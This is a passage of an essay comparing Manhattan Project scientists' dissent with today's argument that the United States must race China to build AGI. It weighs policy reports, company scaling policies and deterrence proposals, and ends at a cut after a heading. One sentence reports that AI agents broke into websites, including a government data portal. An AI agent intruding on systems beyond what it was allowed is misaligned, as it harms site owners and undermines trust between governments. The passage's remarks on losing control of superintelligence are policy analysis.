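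They also wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. By then the Americans had had the Strasbourg papers for more than five months. The scientists may have exaggerated somewhat, but their account suggests that Groves's secrecy had kept scientists in Chicago believing in the original reason for the project long after the evidence had stopped supporting it.

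Most of the report concerned the arms race that would follow the war. Franck and colleagues argued that if countries could agree to control atomic weapons, a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust that an agreement required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

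If no agreement was possible, they thought the United States should delay even a demonstration. They expected other countries to start racing in earnest once it was known that the bomb worked, so keeping quiet would lengthen the American lead. They thought others would need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

The committee also answered the argument that Congress would want a return on its money. The United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using them even to end the war with Japan sooner. Franck and his colleagues thought people would likewise understand that a government might prepare an atomic bomb for use only in an extreme emergency.

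They argued mainly from American security and wrote little about the people who would die in Japan. This may have been tactical, since they were writing to the Secretary of War. But it allowed the reply that ending the war quickly was also in the American interest. They acknowledged that using the bomb might save American lives and argued that even more could be lost as a result of an arms race, but they estimated neither number.

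Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note. He complained that Franck's committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save, although it had. He also complained that it had not mentioned that the world would have no adequate warning about atomic weapons if nobody used one in this war. He assured Stimson that the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel would give its view within days. The panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron. On 16 June the panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier advice. The government released the Franck report in 1946, after a censor inked out a sentence from the passage on why the scientists had built the bomb.

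### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

On 12 July Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. He asked which of five procedures came closest to their view:

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender with few American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
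| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The results can support either side. More than four-fifths of the scientists wanted some kind of demonstration before full use of the bomb, or instead of it. But Compton later pointed out that 87 percent accepted military use if other means failed. The most popular procedure was ambiguous, because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean a harmless explosion or an attack on a military base.

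The answers count against Rotblat's view that most scientists were content to leave the decision to others, since few respondents gave the government a free hand. However, answering a poll takes much less conviction than resigning, and Daniels polled only scientists at Chicago. He also did not ask whether the project should continue.

Szilard had been trying to reach the government since March, when Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died in April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe. Szilard, by contrast, wanted to prevent an arms race.

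In July Szilard wrote a petition to President Truman. An early version asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war. Szilard softened it to attract more support, and 70 scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July. They wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the only defence might have been a counterattack by the same means. They said Germany's defeat had ended this danger.

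The signers described the deterrence rationale and its lapse, but they did not conclude that the work should stop. They wrote that an atomic attack on Japan could not be justified unless the United States had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. They warned that the first country to use the bomb might open an age of destruction on an unimaginable scale. Several of the signers had spent years making the bomb possible, and by then the Trinity test had shown that it worked.

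Szilard also tried to collect signatures at Los Alamos through Edward Teller, but Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate the petition. Teller wrote to Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that protests would not save their souls. He thought using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. A similar argument had kept Wilson at work, but unlike Wilson, Teller was prepared to accept an attack.

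Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July, along with the poll results. The next day the Army issued its order to drop the first bomb. Groves held the petition until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and then passed it to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference and apparently never saw it.

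While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves was seeking evidence against him. In *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945), he asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a conversation with Szilard. Cherwell replied that he had not taken Szilard very seriously, and that Szilard had always had "a bee in his bonnet" about the international implications of such matters.

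### How much influence the scientists had

The hope of influencing how the government used the bomb was a respectable reason to stay. Wilson argued with Oppenheimer, Szilard went to Byrnes, and Franck's committee wrote to Stimson, but none of them changed the plan.

One reason is that officials had already agreed that the project should continue after Germany's defeat. On 27 March 1945 Groves discussed this with the Under Secretary of War, who asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumours and that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. According to Groves's record, which Byers quotes, they agreed that defeating Germany would "remove the race element", which was the original reason for the project, but not the need to go ahead.

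The scientists' complaints also had to pass through people who disagreed with them. Compton carried both the Franck report and the petition to the government while advising it to use the bomb. The Army's limits on meetings kept objectors apart. John Simpson, a young physicist in Chicago, later recalled that he and his friends had been discussing the bomb's future without knowing that Franck and Szilard were doing the same.

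Timing weakened the scientists' position even more. In late 1944 Los Alamos still had to solve implosion, and a group of its best physicists could have delayed the bomb by leaving. But few of them had been told that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat, who left after hearing the news, could not tell the others. By June 1945 everybody knew that Germany had surrendered, but the work was nearly finished and the government could manage without them. Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, but it released him from work he no longer believed in, as he had asked.

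After the war the objectors became much better organised and could speak to the public, but the bomb already existed. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how groups of scientists from the project united as the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of atomic energy.

### Einstein's regret

Einstein never worked on the bomb, and the Army considered him a security risk. But he had signed the 1939 letter to Roosevelt and came to regret it. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would not succeed in making an atomic bomb. In November 1954, a few months before he died, he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, but that the danger of the Germans making the bomb had been some justification. Pauling recorded the conversation in his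 diary, so the wording is secondhand.

According to Pauling, Einstein described the letter as recommending that the United States make atomic bombs. But Einstein had asked only for contact with the physicists, a supply of uranium and faster research, so he seems to have blamed himself for more than he had done. He wished he had not signed, given what he later learned about Germany, but he did not claim that he could have known it in 1939. Rotblat wrote in his 1985 essay that, since he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

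## The claim that AI must be built because a rival will build it

Frisch and Peierls argued in 1940 that Britain needed an atomic bomb because Germany might build one. Some American officials, researchers and companies now argue similarly that the United States must build the most powerful AI as fast as it can, because otherwise China will have it first. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. AI companies also make this argument about each other.

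### Who makes the argument

The best-known official version of this claim is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects American security. In November 2024 the Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Commission also wanted to give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

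Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called American leadership in AGI vital but thought the Apollo programme, which drew on the whole of society, a better model than the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It is meant to apply AI to scientific research, so it is not the programme the Commission proposed.

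Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a fuller case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States to build it well ahead of China and then use part of that lead to work on safety.

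The Trump administration has also made winning an AI race its policy. It called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has promised to remove regulations it thinks would slow American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But administration officials now call all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so by an SI race they may mean anything from chatbot sales to AI far beyond human ability.

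For a company, the rival is often another company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops while others are close behind, a less careful one will take its place and the world will be no safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made the argument about rival nations, calling in an October 2024 essay for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

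### Four premises

The national version of the argument has four premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to have it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. China is racing for it and may have it first.
4. Being first is safer than restraint.

Therefore the United States should build AGI as fast as it can.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, the one about the rival. But the conclusion also depends on the other three. For instance, if the advantage would last only a few months, it would matter much less who came first.

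### How near AGI is

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues cite this survey and add that the predicted dates have since moved much closer, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few believing it has already arrived. AI systems also do much of the programming in AI research, which could speed up progress further.

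The main objection is that nobody can reliably measure how close anyone is to AGI. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and tests of AI ability are imprecise. Progress on these tests may not carry over to work that depends on factories, purchasing departments or slow experiments.

The premise doesn't need a precise date, because a serious chance of AGI within ten years is enough to make planning urgent, and the evidence supports such a chance. But the evidence doesn't show what to plan for, since a short wait leaves less time both to make AGI safe and to build it before China.

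### Whether the lead would last

A country might gain a lasting advantage if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine in *Superintelligence Strategy* an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A country that started six months before its rival would gain five years' worth of progress before the rival began.

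Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a country might find a way to detect submarines anywhere in the ocean, locate every mobile missile launcher, or shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Any of these could weaken a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They also suggest a cyberweapon that could destroy another country's infrastructure without affecting its nuclear forces.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give a decisive military advantage. First, it would have to increase military capability very quickly. If capability rose gradually, other countries could build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader was far ahead. Second, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the weaker country could still threaten to destroy the stronger one's cities.

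There are good reasons to doubt both conditions. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Spies may also steal the leader's methods. In the example above, if the rival then speeds up just as much, the five-year advantage lasts only six calendar months, so the leader would have to use it in that time to make it permanent.

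The effects of AGI might also spread gradually, like those of electricity. A country would then gain most by using AI widely across its economy, which it could do without building the first AGI. The second premise is therefore much less certain than the first. It is most plausible if superintelligence arrives suddenly, when people would also have the least time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Competing and racing

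Racing to superintelligence means trying to build it before anyone else because the first to have it is expected to dominate the rest. A country can compete hard in AI for decades without doing so, by seeking better or cheaper models, more chips, more customers and more useful military systems. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States could keep a general technological advantage over China without such a race.

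People often cite competition as evidence of a race. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's statement that the United States and China are "neck and neck". But the Commission was comparing critical and emerging technologies in general, and it added that the leader varied from one to another. Two countries can be level in many technologies without either having a programme to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained at the time in his Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence".

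A decision by China's leaders to put superintelligence ahead of other uses of AI would be better evidence of a race. They might concentrate the country's best chips and researchers in one project, keep its results secret, and make large sacrifices elsewhere to finish it sooner.

### The case that China is racing

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, finds that state policy and capital support Chinese developers. It describes their free release of models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them.

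Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had announced that February that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

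The models are good enough to make these ambitions credible. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and run, perform near the frontier. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models received 60 percent of the American demand passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Most of those models were Chinese. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

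According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in November 2026 that China's army was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and trying to get around American export controls. Chinese companies had also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, including in Malaysia. China is also trying to replace the foreign technology, and the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on what it calls China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights".

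Finally, a secret race might be hard to detect. Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power, but a developer can use the same building to train an ordinary commercial model or a system meant to become superintelligent. American intelligence might count the chips correctly and still misjudge their purpose. China's leaders could also change their minds. If they decided to race in a year, they would start with skilled engineers, strong companies and a growing chip industry.

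### The case that it is not

Rendall and colleagues find that China is not "obviously talking or behaving", at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They also see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that American actors have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race.

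Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government sees regulation as helping China. That interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not show that the claims are false. China's actions are the stronger part of the case.

China's government has put most of its public emphasis on using AI. In August 2025, its State Council published the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition between countries within a few years would have less reason to care how many factories used today's models.

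Chinese companies also give away some of their best work. If their government thought the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, it would be taking a strange risk by letting Americans download near-frontier models and build on them. The ordinary commercial explanation is that a company that is behind can win users this way. The companies could stop publishing once they caught up, and the House committee thinks they have already begun to make money from their popularity. But for now they are behaving more like competitors for a market than like participants in a secret weapons project.

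Chinese spending is lower than one would expect in an all-out race. Alibaba planned to spend about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. These are the plans of single companies, and a dollar buys more construction in China, so they do not measure the two national efforts. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with a Chinese crash programme led by companies like Alibaba.

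Chips are the most disputed evidence. In the same interview in November 2026, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip and the best one they could buy with a licence. He thought China was trying to build up its own industry and was probably many years behind. A country desperate to have superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get. But Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, and the Commission's evidence about the army shows that at least some Chinese buyers badly want Nvidia's best products. Both accounts could be right if Beijing is willing to accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers, which would suggest a long competition more than a sprint.

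China's leaders also publicly call for cooperation. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This is weak evidence, because a country that is behind gains from sharing and restraint whatever it intends.

### What the gap between models shows

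The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence of whether China is racing to superintelligence. A small gap could result from a national race, ordinary competition between companies, or copying, while a large one could mean that China is not trying, or that it is trying but lacks the chips. Companies may also have better models than the ones they publish.

The House committee finds that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this by asking a rival's model many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. But this works only while there is a better model to copy, so a developer that relied on it entirely would stay close behind the leader without overtaking it.

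This makes a small gap weaker evidence that China will win. It also weakens the case for racing, because each American advance gives Chinese companies something new to copy. If the worry is what China could do with very powerful AI, American companies might help China get it sooner by moving faster, unless they protected their models much better.

Computing power is a better guide to who could build superintelligence first. On the Commission's account, the Chinese chip makers Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia, and the gap in available computing power remains significant, mainly because of American export controls. This makes China less likely to be first, but it also means that the American lead depends partly on policy. The United States had repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing sales of the H200, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it was not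 consistently racing either. The Commerce Department then tightened them again in November 2026, including for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

China is competing hard in AI, and some of its companies say they want to build superintelligence. There is little public evidence that its government has organised a race to build it first. The weaker claim that China may do so and may succeed is harder to reject, just as nobody in 1940 could rule out Germany building a bomb. But unless the fourth premise is also true, this claim justifies only precautions such as better intelligence and tighter security.

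### Whether being first is safer than restraint

The best reason to want a lead in AI is that it can give a country time to work on safety. If the United States were a year ahead of China, it could pause for six months to do that work and still be six months ahead. If it were only a month ahead, the same pause would put it five months behind. Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, writing that a healthy lead gives "room to maneuver". He expected the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

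The reasoning works only if the leader uses the time its lead provides to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. A government that refuses to slow down for fear of losing its lead gains no safety from it. No one, including Aschenbrenner, can say in advance how large a lead is enough, so there will always be a case for extending it further.

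Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. If every leading company promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one of them would have to pause. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, none would. The policy may still be sensible for a company that cannot influence the others, since pausing alone might achieve nothing. But it cannot replace an agreement or a law that applies to all of them.

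Katzke and Futerman raise a more basic objection. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argue that both assumptions make a race more dangerous.

If China's leaders believed that an American project would soon leave them defenceless, they would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. Chinese ignorance of the stakes would contradict the argument for racing, secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres, and a China that thought it could win would mean that the United States might lose.

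Losing control of the system would also be disastrous. By assumption, it could defeat the armed forces of a great power, so its makers could not defeat it if it stopped obeying them. It would have become this powerful very quickly, leaving little time for testing. Even if the makers kept control, a few officials or executives would hold enough power to end democracy in the country the project was meant to protect.

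Rendall and colleagues agree about the danger of losing control but are less sure about war. Political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so either seems unlikely to attack the other over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Disputes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily during a race.

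A supporter of racing can answer Katzke and Futerman's argument by saying that superintelligence might make a country richer and stronger without letting it disarm its rivals. China would then have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to hurry.

### When each side expects the other to race

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer joint restraint to a race, but each would rather race than hold back alone. The numbers below, invented for illustration, give the value of each outcome to the United States, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

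| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---:|---:|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Restraint is better when *q* is above one half. American policy should then depend on what China is likely to do, so evidence for the claim that a rival will build AI matters a great deal.

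Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint only 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever China does, so even proof that China was holding back would not change the American decision. People who agree about China can still disagree about racing, because those who believe the United States could win a race safely will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think even the winner might lose control of its AI will see a trust dilemma.

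In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a race. If American officials wrongly conclude that China is racing, they will start their own programme, which gives Chinese officials good reason to do the same. Rendall and colleagues fear this outcome, and the Commission's public call for a race to AGI could contribute to it.

Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could prevent such mistakes because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their proposal, because AI companies already use the largest data centres to train general-purpose commercial models, and it is hard to say how an inspector could tell such a model from an early superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a treaty without good verification would be ineffective. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods may eventually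 let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be even harder to monitor.

### Deterring a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose answering a rival with a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a project, that it would have to employ many Chinese researchers, and that China would act before it succeeded.

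*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries deter each other from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. If it looked dangerous, agents or hackers could secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, the country could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. A government that expected this response would have little to gain from trying to build a monopoly.

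The idea matters for the fourth premise because a country can threaten a rival's superintelligence project without building superintelligence itself. If the threat works, fear that China will build superintelligence is not enough reason to build it first. Because the threat is to the project, it could deter even a leader who did not care what happened to his cities, as long as he cared whether his AI worked.

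But for this to work, a government would have to notice a dangerous project in time, distinguish it from ordinary commercial work, and make its own limits clear enough for the rival to stay within them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, agreed steps of escalation, and building data centres far from cities. Even so, a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another's most valuable industry. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a major programme.

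The proposal is more convincing as a warning to anyone planning an open bid for dominance than as a stable arrangement. Companies are already approaching the same technology in small commercial steps, so there may be no obvious moment when a rival should act.

### Calls to slow down and talks with China

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published in September 2026, Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, the only one of the three that didn't need its rivals' agreement. The essay is consistent with the policy Anthropic had adopted in February, because in both cases the company would slow down mainly if others did too. Amodei wanted coordination now, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan was to wait until someone had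 won a safe lead.

Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said the dialogue would meet by November. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI had recently acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

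Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed at the meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a statement from the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

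On the same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He was milder afterwards, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, in which he said the United States had to keep its lead.

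As officials have described them, none of these agreements limits how powerful an AI either country may build. But they show that the two governments can agree on some dangers while they compete. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead had made him more willing to talk, which gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support. But Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and so far the United States has used its lead to start talks but not to slow down.

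## How far the wartime comparison applies to AI

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI, two years before the U.S.-China Commission called for one. He predicted that well-meaning people who worked on AI would become convinced of an "AGI gap", a chance of more than 10 percent that a dangerous rival would build AGI first. They would then support a crash programme, most likely an American one prompted by fear of China. If China was not racing, the programme would mainly hasten the arrival of a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe.

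Belfield's historical cases are the Manhattan Project and the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was building a huge lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. He takes the missile case mostly from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg wrote that the missile gap was exactly as unfounded as the earlier fear of a crash Nazi atomic bomb programme.

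Belfield draws three lessons. People should be highly confident that a rival has a crash programme before they support or join one themselves. They should be careful when officials demand secrecy, because secrecy can shut out people who doubt there is a race. Experts should not give up their power too easily, since a government needs them to argue for a crash programme and then to carry it out.

A reader replied that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, though for a mistaken goal. Belfield explained that scientists need not advocate for a project just because it looks inevitable, and need not stay once they learn that there is no race. He gave the example of the hydrogen bomb, where Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Bethe all opposed a crash programme in 1949, lost the argument and continued to take part. Ellsberg thought the only person who had left that programme was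 his own father, who designed factories and kept his reason secret.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In December American intelligence judged that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history of the agency's work on the missile gap.

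By the end of 1959 the analysts no longer thought it was a crash programme. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests over a period in which there were only 15. But the official forecast was still far too high:

| Date | Actual number of ICBM launchers | Official forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
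| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. The analysts did not know this and took the continued testing of the old missile as a sign that it would soon be in service. In February 1960 a CIA official reported that nobody had yet identified a Soviet launch site.

Better intelligence, including satellite photographs, corrected the mistake in 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate from September that the State Department later published, put the number at 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. An estimate in June had put the number at 50 to 100, which a CIA memorandum of 6 September, also published by the State Department, called "probably too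 high". Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that the June estimate had counted exactly four, but that figure comes from later analysis.

At the time, the United States had about 40 ICBMs. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the years when a larger force might have disarmed the United States, but it had chosen not to. Ellsberg concluded from the news that he had misunderstood what Soviet leaders wanted.

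### Hindsight and the choice of cases

One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The reader argued that in 1939 nobody could rule out a murderous government getting the bomb first, and that scepticism is not obviously the right response to uncertainty when the worst outcome is that bad. Belfield largely agreed. His essay had already said that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, and he replied that American actions in 1939–42 and around 1957–59 were defensible. But he thought accurate information would have been very useful in those years, and he found it striking that the United States kept building after the information arrived in 1944 and 1961.

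This is a good reply, but it weakens his first lesson. If it was reasonable to start in 1940, then people cannot always wait until they are highly confident that a rival has a programme. Under that rule, Frisch and Peierls would have had to wait until it was too late. A better rule is to look for evidence as seriously as one builds, and to do so from the start. The Americans did not do this. In December 1942, the month Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, Bush still reported having almost no real information about Germany.

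Another reader pointed out that Americans overestimated a rival in both of Belfield's main cases, but have also underestimated rivals. According to the CIA, an intelligence report of 24 August 1949 repeated the estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet test came five days later. The agency's director argued that the estimate was off by only a "few months", which was true only of the earliest date. Some members of Congress did not accept his argument, the National Security Archive reports.

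Belfield, who had briefly mentioned the Soviet bomb himself, replied that he had not tried to show which mistake is more common, and that two cases could not do so. He wanted AI researchers who knew little history to remember the two cases and ask whether they might be in a similar situation. He saw some reasons to expect overestimates of a threat, such as the money that armed forces can get by stressing one, but called the question open.

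Those two stories alone may lead a reader to expect that rivals are never racing. The American errors of 1949 and 1959 went in opposite directions, but both arose because officials in Washington knew so little about events inside the Soviet Union. The errors support Belfield's advice to find out whether there is a race, and give no reason to assume that there isn't one.

### Projects that outlast their reason

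Pablo Stafforini, commenting on Belfield's essay, drew a separate lesson from the Manhattan Project. People can start a dangerous project because of a mistaken belief that they are in a race, and once they have invested heavily in it, they are much less likely to give it up, even after the evidence has turned against that belief.

Stafforini was only partly right that everyone at Los Alamos had the information that made Rotblat leave. They could all see how long the bomb was taking and that Germany was losing the war, but Chadwick told Rotblat about the intelligence privately. The lesson does apply to Groves, who knew what the Alsos mission had found at Strasbourg and carried on.

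Belfield agreed that stopping a crash programme is probably harder than not starting one, and added that the United States did not slow its missile programme in 1960–62 either. He contrasted President Nixon, who ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who expanded his. Belfield attributed the difference partly to the many Soviet officials and organisations with a stake in the work.

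People at AI companies have a much larger financial stake in their work than the atomic scientists had in theirs. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion piece very hostile to the industry, reports that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its founders and employees held $433 billion of that at the end of the first day of trading. The physicists at Los Alamos drew salaries and owned no part of the bomb. If the evidence about China changed, many of the people best placed to act on it would lose money by doing so.

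### What an imperfect analogy can do

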